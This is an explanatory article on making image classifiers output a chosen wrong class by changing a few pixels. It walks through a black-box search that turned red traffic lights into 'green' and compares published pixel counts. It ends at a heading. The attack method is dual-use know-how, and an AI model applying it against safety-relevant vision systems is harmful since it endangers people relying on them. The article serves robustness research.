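# Forcing an image classifier to output a chosen class by changing few pixels: search, measurement and meaning

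## What does it mean to force a chosen class by changing a few pixels?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list. Researchers have known since the early 2010s that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make such a network output the wrong label. Some researchers measure how few pixels must change to change the label. A stricter version of the problem is to choose the wrong label in advance and find how few pixels must change for the classifier to output it.

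Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a network that had won a public contest for recognising traffic lights in dashboard-camera pictures. The network outputs "red", "green", or a third class for pictures without a traffic light. In one picture of a red light, their program changed a single pixel, and the network then output "green" with 90 per cent confidence. Anyone looking at the altered picture would still see a red light. The program also made the network output "green" for every test picture that it had not already classified as "green", changing the pictures by an average L0 distance of 3.23. Wicker and colleagues concede that such cases are somewhat artificial, because a car's controller would also use other sensors.

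### What the classifier computes

The network receives a greyscale picture as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, one for the strength of each colour channel (red, green and blue). Picture files store the same values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The traffic-light network takes colour pictures of 112 by 112 pixels, so each picture is 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 numbers.

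The network uses these numbers to compute one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax, the last step, converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, and people treat these as probabilities. Suppose a picture gets logits of 2 for "red", 1 for "green" and 0 for "no light". The softmax raises e to the power of each logit, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their sum. The probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the network outputs "red". The 90 per cent in the traffic-light case is also a softmax probability.

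The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the classifier always outputs the class with the highest logit. The margin is the current class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, here 2 − 1 = 1. Once the margin drops below zero, the classifier outputs a different class, but not necessarily the one the tester chose. For example, if a change to the picture raises the "no light" logit from 0 to 2.5 and leaves the other two unchanged, the margin becomes negative, but the classifier is no closer to outputting "green".

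Many searches for such changes use the gradient of a score, which is a list of slopes, one for each number in the picture. Each slope is the rate at which the score would rise or fall if that number alone changed slightly.

Most experiments in this field use one of three public collections of labelled pictures.

| Test set | Pictures | Size in pixels | Numbers per picture | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
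| MNIST | greyscale handwritten digits | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour pictures of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs of many kinds of object | usually 224 × 224, after resizing | 150,528 | 1,000 |

MNIST holds 70,000 digits and remains popular partly because its small images make searches fast. Norton and Qi (2017) chose it for this reason for *ADVERSARIAL-PLAYGROUND*, an online teaching tool that had to respond while the user waited. Image size also affects how to interpret a pixel count. One pixel is about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 image but only a fifty-thousandth of an ImageNet one, so changing ten pixels alters a much larger share of the CIFAR-10 image.

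### How to measure a change

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly now gets it wrong. A picture's true label depends on human perception, which is hard to model or test, as Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) point out in *Feature Squeezing*. Researchers therefore start from a picture that the classifier labels correctly, keep the alteration within some limit, and assume that people would still give the altered picture its old label.

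Setting the limit requires a measure of distance between pictures, and three are in common use. The L0 distance, also known as the Hamming distance, is the number of places in which two pictures differ. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L-infinity distance is the largest single difference.

The L0, L2 and L-infinity distances can give very different measures of the same change. Turning one pixel of an MNIST digit from black to white gives a distance of 1 under all three. Shifting every pixel by one step on the 0-to-255 scale gives an L-infinity distance of 0.004 and an L2 distance of 0.11, and nobody would notice the difference, yet the L0 distance is 784, the largest possible for a picture of that size. Changes of this second kind also fool networks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*,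 Carlini and Wagner (2016) made Inception v3, a well-known ImageNet classifier, mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

L0 ignores how much each pixel changes. A faint tint and a jump from black to white both count as one change, so minimising L0 does nothing to keep the individual changes small. Wicker and colleagues' program sets each value it changes to the top or bottom of its range. The results are often easy to see, for instance as a bright speck, so a low L0 distance is no evidence that a change is invisible. None of the three distances matches human perception well. Wicker and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose among them, and Carlini and Wagner decline to rank them.

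### Pixel count and channel count

For colour pictures, the definition of L0 doesn't specify what counts as a "place". The pixel count treats each pixel as one place, which counts once if any of its three values changes. The channel count treats each red, green or blue value as a place, so one pixel can add up to three. The table shows a picture of three pixels and two ways to alter it, with values from 0 to 255 in the order red, green, blue.

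| | Original | Alteration A | Alteration B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 200, 40, 40 | 255, 255, 255 | 200, 255, 40 |
| Pixel 2 | 90, 90, 90 | 90, 255, 90 | 90, 255, 90 |
| Pixel 3 | 30, 60, 120 | 30, 60, 120 | 30, 255, 120 |
| Pixel count | | 2 | 3 |
| Channel count | | 4 | 3 |

Alteration A changes fewer pixels and alteration B changes fewer channel values, so which is smaller depends on the unit we count. The same happens with real networks. In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of one search on a small CIFAR-10 network, accepting any wrong class. The version that minimised channels changed 14 channel values across 10 pixels, and the version that minimised pixels changed 18 channel values across 6 pixels.

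Heshmati and colleagues argue for counting changed pixels, since a person sees a changed pixel whether one of its colour channels changed or all three. Carlini and Wagner also count pixels, and see little sense in letting a search change one colour but not another. Other work, such as *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024), treats each channel value as a separate input. In a CIFAR-10 picture, its search can therefore choose among 3,072 channel values, while a search that counts pixels chooses among 1,024 pixels.

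Without the altered images, nobody can convert exactly between the number of changed pixels and the number of changed channels. The channel count is at least the pixel count and at most three times as large. Wicker and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 results, counted in channels, with Carlini and Wagner's average of 5.8 pixels, and warned in a footnote that this average could correspond to anything from 5.8 to 17.4 channels. On greyscale MNIST the two counts are equal, because each pixel has only one value.

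### The distance to a class

With a distance in hand, the central definitions are short. Write x for the original picture, x′ for an altered one, and t for the target class, the wrong class that the tester has chosen. The targeted distance from x to t is the smallest L0 change after which the classifier outputs t:

D(x, t) = the minimum of L0(x, x′) over all pictures x′ with output t.

The untargeted distance is the smallest change after which it outputs any wrong class at all, which makes it the smallest of the targeted distances:

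D(x) = the minimum of D(x, t) over all wrong classes t.

If a picture of a red light is 3 pixels away from "green" and 2 pixels away from "no light", its untargeted distance is 2. The untargeted distance is never more than the distance to a chosen class, and it is usually smaller. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted search as a quicker but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted search for every wrong class and keeping the closest result. A picture that the classifier already gets wrong has an untargeted distance of 0, so including such pictures lowers the average.

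Wicker and colleagues define safety in the same terms. A classifier has targeted safety for class t within distance d of a picture x if it does not output t for any picture within that distance, that is, if D(x, t) is greater than d. Non-targeted safety requires this for every wrong class, so D(x) must be greater than d. With d = 2, the red light in the example is safe with respect to "green" but lacks non-targeted safety, because changing two pixels is enough to produce "no light". "Safety" in this sense is a property of one classifier, one picture and one distance, and is not a direct measure of the car's safety.

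Finding the smallest number of pixels that forces the chosen class is hard. A picture of 112 by 112 pixels contains about 329 billion different sets of three pixels, and each pixel in a set can take any of 16.8 million colours. Cinà and colleagues note that minimising L0 is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every instance as the problem grows. Practical searches therefore return the best alteration they find, which may not be the smallest. If a search turns "red" into "green" with three pixels, the targeted distance is at most 3, and the picture does not have targeted safety within distance 3. If the search finds nothing, the distance may be large or the search may be weak. Only a proof, called a certificate, can rule out all changes up to a stated size and so give a lower bound on the distance.

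### What a search may use, and what it returns

Security researchers mostly call these searches "attacks", whether or not anyone means harm, and sort them by access to the network. A white-box search has access to the network's parameters and gradients, while a black-box search receives only its outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides black-box searches into those that receive scores or probabilities for the classes and those that receive only the final label. It also describes "gray-box" cases in between, such as a searcher who knows the network's design but not its parameters.

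The usual defence of white-box access, which sounds generous to an attacker, is that it tests the worst case and that a company checking its own classifier has the parameters anyway. Carlini and Wagner add that an outsider can train a substitute network on the original's outputs, search the substitute with full access, and apply the results to the original. Black-box searches are closer to what a stranger with a camera or a web connection could do, and they work when the tester isn't allowed to see inside the product.

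Searches also differ in what they measure. A minimum-distance search tries to change as few pixels as possible and returns the number changed for each picture. A fixed-budget search may change at most k pixels and either succeeds or fails. Its results are usually summarised as robust accuracy, the percentage of test pictures still classified correctly after a search with a given budget. Suppose five pictures are all classified correctly at first and have untargeted distances of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 pixels. A perfect fixed-budget search with k = 3 causes four of them to be misclassified, so robust accuracy is 20 per cent. The distances give the robust accuracy for every k, but one run at k = 3 does not show that the fifth picture needs 12 changed pixels.

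In practice the two kinds of search are not interchangeable, because each is imperfect and works best at the task it was designed for. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares several searches at fixed pixel budgets on CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist adversarial examples. The minimum-distance search σ-zero and an older method, PGD₀, failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many pictures as the standard combination of fixed-budget searches.

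### Why one wrong class can matter more than the others

An untargeted search treats all errors alike, but people who use a classifier rarely do. A malware filter that flags a harmless file causes a nuisance, while one that passes a malicious file as harmless fails at its purpose. *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes red-to-green errors, which make a vehicle move when it should stop, from green-to-red errors, which make it stop when it should move. Both can cause accidents at a junction, but of different kinds, so a tester may well want a separate figure for each error.

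The vehicle's other systems also catch some errors more easily than others. Pavlitska and colleagues observe that a stored map of traffic-light positions can reveal when a light is missing from the classifier's output. The map cannot reveal that a light's colour is wrong. The same researchers demonstrated such colour swaps with printed patches mounted under real traffic lights, including in trials with a self-driving research vehicle in a closed test area. The patches change far more than a handful of pixels, so the trials do not show that a few-pixel change would work on the road, but they do support choosing "green" as the class to test for. If a network's three outputs are "red", "green" and "no light", an untargeted search that starts from a red light stops at whichever of the other two it reaches first, and the tester learns how far away "green" is only if that is "green".

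## How did the targeted safety search on traffic lights work, and what did it find?

There are about 2.6 trillion ways to change three pixels of a 112 by 112 traffic-light picture, even if each changed pixel can only become fully white or fully black, so a search needs a way to choose which pixels to try first. Gradients would show which pixels affect the output most, but Wicker and colleagues wanted a method that works without access to the network's internals. Their program uses the picture itself to find promising pixels.

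### Choosing where to look

The program first runs SIFT (the Scale-Invariant Feature Transform), an algorithm David Lowe published in 1999. SIFT finds distinctive spots in a picture without using a neural network. It blurs the picture by several amounts and subtracts each blurred copy from the next. It then looks for points where the result is higher or lower than at every neighbouring point, including the neighbours at slightly more and slightly less blur. Such a point, called a keypoint, marks a patch that is lighter or darker than its surroundings, such as a lit lamp in a dark housing. SIFT repeats the process on smaller copies of the picture to find larger patches.

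For each keypoint, the program keeps four numbers: the horizontal and vertical position, the size of the patch, and the response strength, which reflects how consistently the patch shows up across different amounts of blur. It then uses the keypoints to give every pixel a probability. Over each keypoint it places a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve of statistics, centred on the keypoint and about as wide as the patch. Each curve gets a weight:

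weight of a keypoint = its response strength ÷ the sum of all response strengths.

The weighted curves together form a Gaussian mixture. To draw a pixel from it, the program picks a keypoint at random according to the weights, and then a pixel at random from the curve around that keypoint. If a picture has only two keypoints, with response strengths of 6 and 2, the program picks the stronger one 75 per cent of the time. Every pixel has some chance of selection, but most draws land near strong keypoints. (The formula in the paper multiplies the curves together, where a mixture would add them. The sampling procedure in the appendix is the usual additive one.)

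The search uses SIFT keypoints only as a starting guess about which parts of a picture matter to the network. Wicker and colleagues regard SIFT as a reasonable stand-in for human perception, but they warn that it may not pick out the same features as a neural network. The program therefore adjusts its choices based on which changes alter the output. The researchers think the search would work even from random starting probabilities, though more slowly.

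### The search as a game

Wicker and colleagues describe the search as a game in which two players take turns to alter the picture. The feature player chooses a keypoint, and the pixel player then chooses a pixel near it and a direction, up or down. In the experiments, "up" turns the pixel white by setting its colour values to the maximum, and "down" turns it black by setting them to the minimum. The network classifies the new picture, and the feature player chooses again.

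In a targeted search, a play of the game ends when the network outputs the target class. It also ends if the picture has moved further from the original than some maximum distance d. The reward is

R = 1 ÷ L0(x, x′),

where x is the original picture and x′ is the altered one. If distance counts pixels, a play that reaches "green" after two pixels earns 1/2, and one that takes five pixels earns 1/5. A play that goes beyond d without reaching "green" earns less than 1/d, so it always earns less than a play that succeeds within d. The reward depends only on the distance and the class that the network outputs. It doesn't use the probabilities, let alone the gradients.

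The full definition allows a second measure of distance, which compares the Gaussian mixtures of the two pictures and is meant to capture how different they look to a person. The researchers left this measure out when comparing their results with those of other methods.

In all the reported experiments, the feature player and the pixel player cooperate to find the smallest change. The theory also covers a pixel player who works against the feature player, and one who picks pixels at random from the mixture. When the players cooperate, the game amounts to a single search that makes each choice in two stages. This helps because a picture has far fewer keypoints than pixels, so the search can learn which regions are worth exploring before it settles on particular pixels.

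### Exploring the possible plays

There are too many possible plays to try them all. For pictures the size of MNIST or CIFAR-10, Wicker and colleagues put the number of game states at roughly 1,000 to the power of 20. Their program explores a small part of them with Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from programs that play board games. The possible plays form a tree. The original picture is at the root, the pictures one manipulation away are on the next level, those two manipulations away are on the level after that, and so on. The program repeats four steps:

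1. It starts at the root and moves down through the part of the tree it has already explored, at each point taking the branch with the highest score.
2. When it reaches the edge of the explored part, it adds the next possible moves to the tree.
3. From each new position, it plays on at random until the play ends. In these random plays it picks keypoints by response strength and pixels from the Gaussian mixture.
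4. It works out the reward and adds it to the running total of every position on the way back to the root.

The score in step 1 balances branches that have done well against branches that the program has hardly tried:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln N ÷ n),

where N is the number of visits to the current position and n is the number of times the program has taken this branch from it. Suppose N is 20. A branch with 10 visits and an average reward of 0.30 scores 0.30 + 0.77 = 1.07. A branch with 2 visits and an average reward of 0.20 scores 0.20 + 1.73 = 1.93, so the program tries that one next, despite its lower average. As the visits accumulate, the added term shrinks and the average reward counts for more.

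When the time limit for a move runs out, the program makes the branch with the highest average reward the new root and continues from there. The whole search has a separate time limit. For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, the paper gives 20 seconds for the whole search and 60 seconds for each move. These figures are probably swapped, since a 60-second move could not finish within a 20-second search, and the results table gives a limit of one minute. The program can also stop after a fixed number of consecutive attempts, such as 10 or 20, without improving on the best result. Wicker and colleagues do not say which rule ended the traffic-light searches, which each took well under a second.

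The released software also has a "backtracking" step, presumably to undo changes that turned out to be unnecessary. The paper mentions a refinement procedure but hardly describes it. In *SafeCV*, a modified copy of the code, the GitHub user 853108389 documents a setting for how many pixels to remove at each backtracking step. The user also reports that the original code did not run until they corrected it.

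Given unlimited time, the search would cover the whole tree and find the smallest change that its moves can produce. Wicker and colleagues prove that a complete search could, under certain conditions, show that no adversarial example exists within a given distance. In practice the search stops early, and its moves use only two of the 16.8 million possible colours, so the pixel counts it finds are upper bounds on the true minimum. A one-pixel result is exact, because a successful change must alter at least one pixel.

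### The traffic-light test

The network came from a contest run by Nexar, a company that uses smartphones as dashboard cameras. Nexar gave entrants 18,659 labelled pictures for training and scored entries on accuracy and small file size, because it wanted networks that could run on a phone. Wicker and colleagues say they tested the winning network, but the code they cite is by Alon Burg, who came third. David Brailovsky won with a combination of several networks.

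Burg's network is small, with three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. Burg's notes, *Nexar Challenge*, list 319,011 adjustable parameters, about half as many as in the network that Wicker and colleagues used for handwritten digits. Wicker and colleagues give the accuracy of Burg's network as above 90 per cent, but according to their appendix it peaked at around 90 per cent on the training pictures and 87 per cent on the test pictures, so it misclassified about one in eight unaltered test pictures.

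The first search was untargeted and used 1,000 pictures. Changing an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 numbers in a picture was enough to change the network's output. The search took 0.303 seconds per picture, including reading and writing files. The targeted search towards "green" used the 500 pictures from the same set that the network did not already label "green". It succeeded on all 500, changing an average of 3.23 numbers (the L0 distance) and taking 0.21 seconds per picture.

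In three of the paper's examples, changing one pixel in a picture of a red light made the network output "green", with 68, 78 and 95 per cent confidence. One-pixel changes also made it output "red" for two green lights, with 56 and 76 per cent confidence. For many pictures, the search found such a change within eight simulations.

The number of pixels the search needed to change matters more than its 100 per cent success rate. With no limit on that number, the search could in principle succeed by replacing the whole picture with one of a green light.

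The average distance of 3.23 to "green" comes from 500 pictures that were not all of red lights, and the paper has no separate average for red lights. Wicker and colleagues selected the pictures by the network's output, so the set includes some that the network labelled as having no traffic light. Nexar defines that label as no light in the driving direction, so such a picture may still contain a light meant for other traffic. Given the network's error rate, the set probably also includes some green lights that the network had misread, and for these the search would have corrected a mistake.

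### Why the targeted average is lower

The average distance was 3.23 in the targeted search and 4.85 in the untargeted search, even though a picture's targeted distance is never smaller than its untargeted distance. If both figures use the same unit, the most likely reason is that they cover different pictures. Only the untargeted average includes the roughly 500 pictures that the network already labelled "green".

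Suppose that on the 500 pictures common to both searches, the untargeted search did no worse than the targeted one, and so averaged at most 3.23. For the average over all 1,000 to come out at 4.85, the other 500 must have averaged at least

2 × 4.85 − 3.23 = 6.47.

On this reading, moving the network away from "green" took about twice as many changes as moving it to "green". The running times are consistent with this. If the untargeted search also took 0.21 seconds on the shared half, it took about 0.40 seconds on the pictures labelled "green".

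The supposition is plausible but not certain. An untargeted search accepts "green" as well as the remaining class, so any random play that reaches "green" would have ended at the same point or earlier in an untargeted search. With the same effort, the untargeted search should therefore do at least as well on average. But both searches rely on chance and stop early, so each figure is only an upper bound on the true average distance. If the untargeted search had averaged 4.85 on both halves, it would have used 50 per cent more changes on the shared half than the targeted search did. Separate averages for the two halves would show whether the supposition is right, but the paper doesn't include them.

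The small number of classes also matters, because a "red" image can be misclassified as only two other classes. When "green" is the closer of the two, targeting it requires no more pixel changes than accepting either wrong class.

### Channel values or pixels?

The calculation above assumes that both averages use the same unit. Wicker and colleagues give 4.85 as a number of "dimensions", their term for channel values, but give 3.23 only as an average L0. The unit matters a lot because each move in their search changes all three channel values of a pixel, except any already at its limit. The table converts the averages to pixels under three possible readings.

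| Unit of 4.85 | Unit of 3.23 | Untargeted average | Targeted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| channel values | channel values | about 1.6 pixels | about 1.1 pixels |
| pixels | pixels | 4.85 pixels | 3.23 pixels |
| channel values | pixels | about 1.6 pixels | 3.23 pixels |

If 3.23 is a number of channel values, the targeted search changed little more than one pixel per picture on average. If we ignore channel values already at their limit, at least 92 per cent of the pictures must then have turned "green" after a single pixel was changed. If instead 4.85 is a number of channel values and 3.23 is a number of pixels, there is no puzzle, because reaching "green" took about twice as many pixels as reaching any new output.

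The reported distances seem more likely to count channel values than pixels. The most direct evidence is a footnote on the units of Carlini and Wagner's results, where Wicker and colleagues state that their own L0 distances count dimensions. All the red-to-green examples they show needed only one pixel, which also fits this reading, although researchers naturally choose striking examples. However, Huang, one of the study's three authors, defines the L0 norm as the number of changed pixels in the lecture slides *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, though for a different method. The software's documentation lists the result as "L0 Severity" without a unit. Nobody can be sure which unit was used without the altered pictures or the count for each one.

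Under any of these readings, changing a few pixels was enough to make this network output "green". But treating 3.23 as a number of pixels may overstate the distance threefold.

### Comparison with other searches

Wicker and colleagues also ran untargeted searches on 1,000 MNIST pictures and 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They compared the average L0 distances with those Carlini and Wagner had published for their own search and for two versions of an earlier method, JSMA (the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack). All three are white-box searches that use gradients. The table gives the averages as they appear in the comparison.

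| Search | Access | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | white-box | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| Wicker and colleagues | black-box | 14.1 | 9 |
| JSMA, using softmax outputs | white-box | 17 | 25 |
| JSMA, using logits | white-box | 20 | 20 |

The borrowed figures come from targeted searches, which might seem to make the comparison unfair. But they are what Carlini and Wagner call the "best case", the result for the easiest wrong class. That is an estimate of the untargeted distance, so the comparison does set like against like in this respect. (Their table has 5.9 for CIFAR-10, where Wicker and colleagues have 5.8.)

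Other conditions differed, as each team trained its own networks and used a different sample of pictures. Carlini and Wagner also included pictures that the network already misclassified, and counted each as a distance of zero. Their CIFAR-10 network was only 80 per cent accurate, so zeros made up about a fifth of the results. Without them, the average would be about 7.4 pixels instead of 5.9. Their MNIST network was 99.5 per cent accurate, so the zeros hardly change the average there.

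The comparison is clearer on MNIST, because its pictures are greyscale and so the pixel and channel counts are the same. There the black-box search needed about two-thirds more pixels than Carlini and Wagner's, but fewer than both versions of JSMA. It was also faster. Wicker and colleagues limited it to a minute per picture, and report that JSMA needs several minutes and that Carlini and Wagner's search takes ten times as long as JSMA. Carlini and Wagner report a shorter time for their own method, with no search taking more than a few minutes.

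The units of the CIFAR-10 result are uncertain, as they are for the traffic lights. If the 9 counts channel values, as the footnote states, it corresponds to about three pixels, fewer than Carlini and Wagner's 5.8. That fits poorly with Wicker and colleagues' conclusion that their search could not beat Carlini and Wagner's. If the 9 counts pixels, the conclusion makes sense but the footnote is wrong.

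A later study showed that the search can miss smaller changes. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) compared several search methods, including the software from the traffic-light study, on 1,000 test pictures. Huang and Kwiatkowska worked on both studies. The newer method found smaller changes than the older software on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it ran 357 times faster on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it changed an average of 2.62 pixels. Ruan and colleagues did not repeat the traffic-light test, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the figure of 3.23 overstates the smallest change needed.

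The original search did find the smallest change for some pictures. Wicker and colleagues report that, within 50 attempts, it settled on two-pixel changes that made the network take one MNIST "two" for a "seven" and one "six" for a "five". They confirmed that no smaller change was available in the game for either digit. Other digits needed changes to four or six pixels.

### Larger photographs

The numbers were much higher for VGG16, a well-known ImageNet classifier. The table lists the four examples in the paper and its appendix. The search again accepted any wrong class.

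| Original class | New class | Manipulations | Confidence in the new class |
|---|---|---|---|
| great white shark | tiger shark | 113 | 42% |
| crutch | bakery | 143 | not given |
| ice lolly | nipple | 241 | 30% |
| pinwheel | radio telescope | 287 | 21% |

Each manipulation changes one pixel. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, so even 287 manipulations change less than 0.6 per cent of the picture. That is still a far larger share than one pixel of a traffic-light picture, which is 0.008 per cent. The search settled on these results after about 20 simulations, but that doesn't prove that changing fewer pixels wouldn't work. With full access to a different ImageNet network, Carlini and Wagner needed an average of only 48 pixels to produce any wrong class.

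The appendix also has four targeted examples with ImageNet classes, which Wicker and colleagues included to show how the Gaussian mixture changes with the target. Making the classifier output "crane" took changes to 572 pixels, "bell" 1,895, "fountain" 2,172 and "castle" 2,553. Each count comes from a single simulation without the refinement step, so much smaller changes probably exist.

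## Why does a chosen class usually take more pixels than any wrong class?

In Wicker and colleagues' ImageNet examples, forcing a chosen class took far more pixels than forcing just any wrong class. The targeted runs were too rough for the exact numbers to mean much, but the fewest pixels needed for a chosen class can never be lower than the fewest needed for any wrong class, because reaching the chosen class also counts as reaching a wrong one.

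### The inequality

Suppose that changing three pixels makes a classifier output "green" for a red light. "Green" is a wrong class, so the same change would also count as a success for an untargeted search. In the same way, every picture with output t is a picture with a wrong output, so the closest wrong picture is at least as close as the closest picture with output t:

D(x) ≤ D(x, t) for every wrong class t.

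The closest misclassified picture is assigned to some wrong class, and for that class the targeted and untargeted distances are equal. The untargeted distance is therefore the minimum of the targeted distances over all wrong classes. If a classifier has only two classes, there is only one wrong class, so the two distances are the same.

The average targeted distance is also at least as large as the average untargeted distance if both cover the same pictures. The gap can be wide even when every class is close to some of the pictures. Suppose one picture is 1 pixel from class B and 4 from class C, and another is 4 pixels from B and 1 from C. The average untargeted distance is 1 pixel, but the average distance is 2.5 pixels to B and 2.5 to C.

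An imperfect search may change fewer pixels to reach a chosen class than to reach any wrong class. In *RLGPA*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) tested an older black-box search, SparseEvo, on CIFAR-10. It changed a median of 2.15 per cent of the channel values in untargeted runs and 1.81 per cent in targeted runs. The untargeted runs probably stopped further from their minimum because they could query the network only 500 times, compared with 2,000 times for the targeted runs.

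A tester can avoid such results by searching for each wrong class in turn and counting any success as an untargeted success too. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) counted this way in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. Changing one pixel produced at least one wrong class for 64 to 73 per cent of their small colour pictures, depending on the network, but reached only about two of the nine wrong classes per picture.

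### Every other score counts

An untargeted search succeeds when any other class's logit is higher than the original class's. A targeted search succeeds only when the target's logit is higher than all the others, so with ten classes it must satisfy nine comparisons at once instead of any one of nine.

This example has three classes and five pixels that a search may change. The network outputs class A at first. For simplicity, the pixels' effects add up, which they rarely do exactly in a real network. A tie does not count as a success.

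| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Pixel 1 adds | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Pixel 2 adds | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| Pixels 3, 4 and 5 each add | 0 | +1.5 | 0 |

The next table shows the scores after some of the possible changes.

| Pixels changed | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | C |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | C |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | tie between A and B |
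| 3, 4 and 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 4 | B |

Changing pixel 1 is enough to produce a wrong class, so the untargeted distance is 1. Class B is harder to reach. Changing pixel 2 closes the whole gap of 3 between A and B, which makes it look like the best first step, but it raises C by more than it raises B. After pixels 2 and 3 are changed, B is ahead of A, but the network outputs C.

No other pair of pixels works. Any pair that includes pixel 1 or pixel 2 leaves C with the highest score, and changing any two of pixels 3, 4 and 5 only gives B the same score as A. Changing all three makes the network output B, so the targeted distance is 3. This smallest set leaves out pixel 2, even though changing that pixel raises B's score the most relative to A's.

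Carlini and Wagner build this condition into their targeted search, which subtracts the target's score from the highest score among the other classes and tries to reduce the result. Heshmati and colleagues turn a targeted search into an untargeted one by resetting the target at every step to the most probable wrong class. In the example, their search would first target C.

### How testers choose the target

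The average number of pixels changed in a targeted experiment depends heavily on the rule for choosing the target class. The table shows four common rules and their results in the five-pixel example.

| Rule | How the tester chooses | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest class | search for every wrong class and keep the smallest change | C, 1 pixel |
| Random class | draw one wrong class at random | B or C, 2 pixels on average |
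| Hardest class | search for every wrong class and keep the largest of the smallest changes | B, 3 pixels |
| Least likely class | take the class with the lowest score on the unaltered picture | B, 3 pixels |

Carlini and Wagner call the first three rules the best, average and worst case. Heshmati and colleagues also report a "worst case", but they mean the least likely class. That class may not be the hardest to reach, because a few pixels can sometimes raise a low score quickly. If pixel 3 added 4 to B's score instead of 1.5, one pixel would be enough to reach B, even though B starts last. With perfect searches, the distance to the least likely class is never more than the distance to the hardest one. Measuring it takes one search per picture, while finding the hardest ImageNet class takes 999.

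Carlini and Wagner reduced that computation on ImageNet by trying a random 100 of the 1,000 classes. They say they approximated the best and worst cases this way, but they label the columns in their results table "untargeted" and "least likely". If the figures come from the random samples, the closest class would be missing from the sample about nine times in ten. The "untargeted" figure would then be somewhat too high, and the "least likely" figure would be too low as an estimate for the hardest class.

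### How large the gap is

The table gives the average number of pixels Carlini and Wagner changed. Every search succeeded. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the first column is the easiest class and the last is the hardest. For ImageNet, the first column is "untargeted" and the last is "least likely".

| Test set | Easiest class or untargeted | Random class | Hardest or least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
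| MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| ImageNet | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, a random target took about twice as many pixels as the easiest one, and the hardest target took about four times as many. On ImageNet the ratios were 8.5 and 108. The CIFAR-10 average for the easiest class is lowered by zeros for misclassified pictures. Without them, a random target would take about 1.8 times as many pixels as the easiest, close to the 1.9 on MNIST. The ratios hardly changed when Carlini and Wagner tested networks trained with defensive distillation, a method meant to make networks harder to fool. The averages for the easiest, random and hardest targets rose slightly, to 10, 19 and 36 pixels on MNIST and 7.4, 15 and 29 on CIFAR-10.

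Carlini and Wagner point out that an ImageNet picture has 114 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit, so a much smaller share of them must change. This holds for untargeted searches (0.05 per cent on ImageNet, against 1.1 per cent on MNIST) and for random targets (0.5 per cent against 2), but in the last column the share is larger on ImageNet (5.8 per cent) than on MNIST (4.2 per cent).

The choice of target matters more for L0 than for the other distances. On ImageNet, reaching the least likely class took a change 108 times as large as reaching any wrong class when measured in L0, but only 7 times as large in L2 and 2.5 times in L-infinity. This is partly arithmetic, because if every changed pixel moves by the same amount, changing 100 times as many pixels multiplies the L2 distance by only 10 and leaves the L-infinity distance unchanged.

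Some of the measured gap comes from weaknesses in the searches, which tend to do worse on hard targets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the hardest class took 6 to 10 times as many pixels as the easiest with JSMA, the older method, but 4 times as many with Carlini and Wagner's search. A later search, from *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), did about as well as Carlini and Wagner's on the easiest class but changed up to 17 per cent fewer pixels for the hardest class on MNIST. So Carlini and Wagner's pixel counts were probably further above the minimum for hard targets than for easy ones.

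Heshmati and colleagues found much larger differences between searches when they compared their own pixel-minimising search with PGD₀ on a small CIFAR-10 network and two ImageNet networks, ResNet152 and the vision transformer ViT-s16. The table gives the numbers of pixels changed.

| Network | Search | Any wrong class | Least likely class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network | Heshmati and colleagues | 6 | 16 | 2.7 |
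| Small CIFAR-10 network | PGD₀ | 7 | 22 | 3.1 |
| ResNet152 | Heshmati and colleagues | 98 | 396 | 4.0 |
| ResNet152 | PGD₀ | 393 | 2,496 | 6.4 |
| ViT-s16 | Heshmati and colleagues | 211 | 501 | 2.4 |
| ViT-s16 | PGD₀ | 170 | 2,966 | 17.4 |

On ViT-s16, PGD₀ did better than the newer search when any wrong class was acceptable, but it changed six times as many pixels as the newer search to reach the least likely class. The search method may also explain much of the 5,200 pixels in Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet results, although they tested a different network with larger pictures.

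### More classes, wider gap

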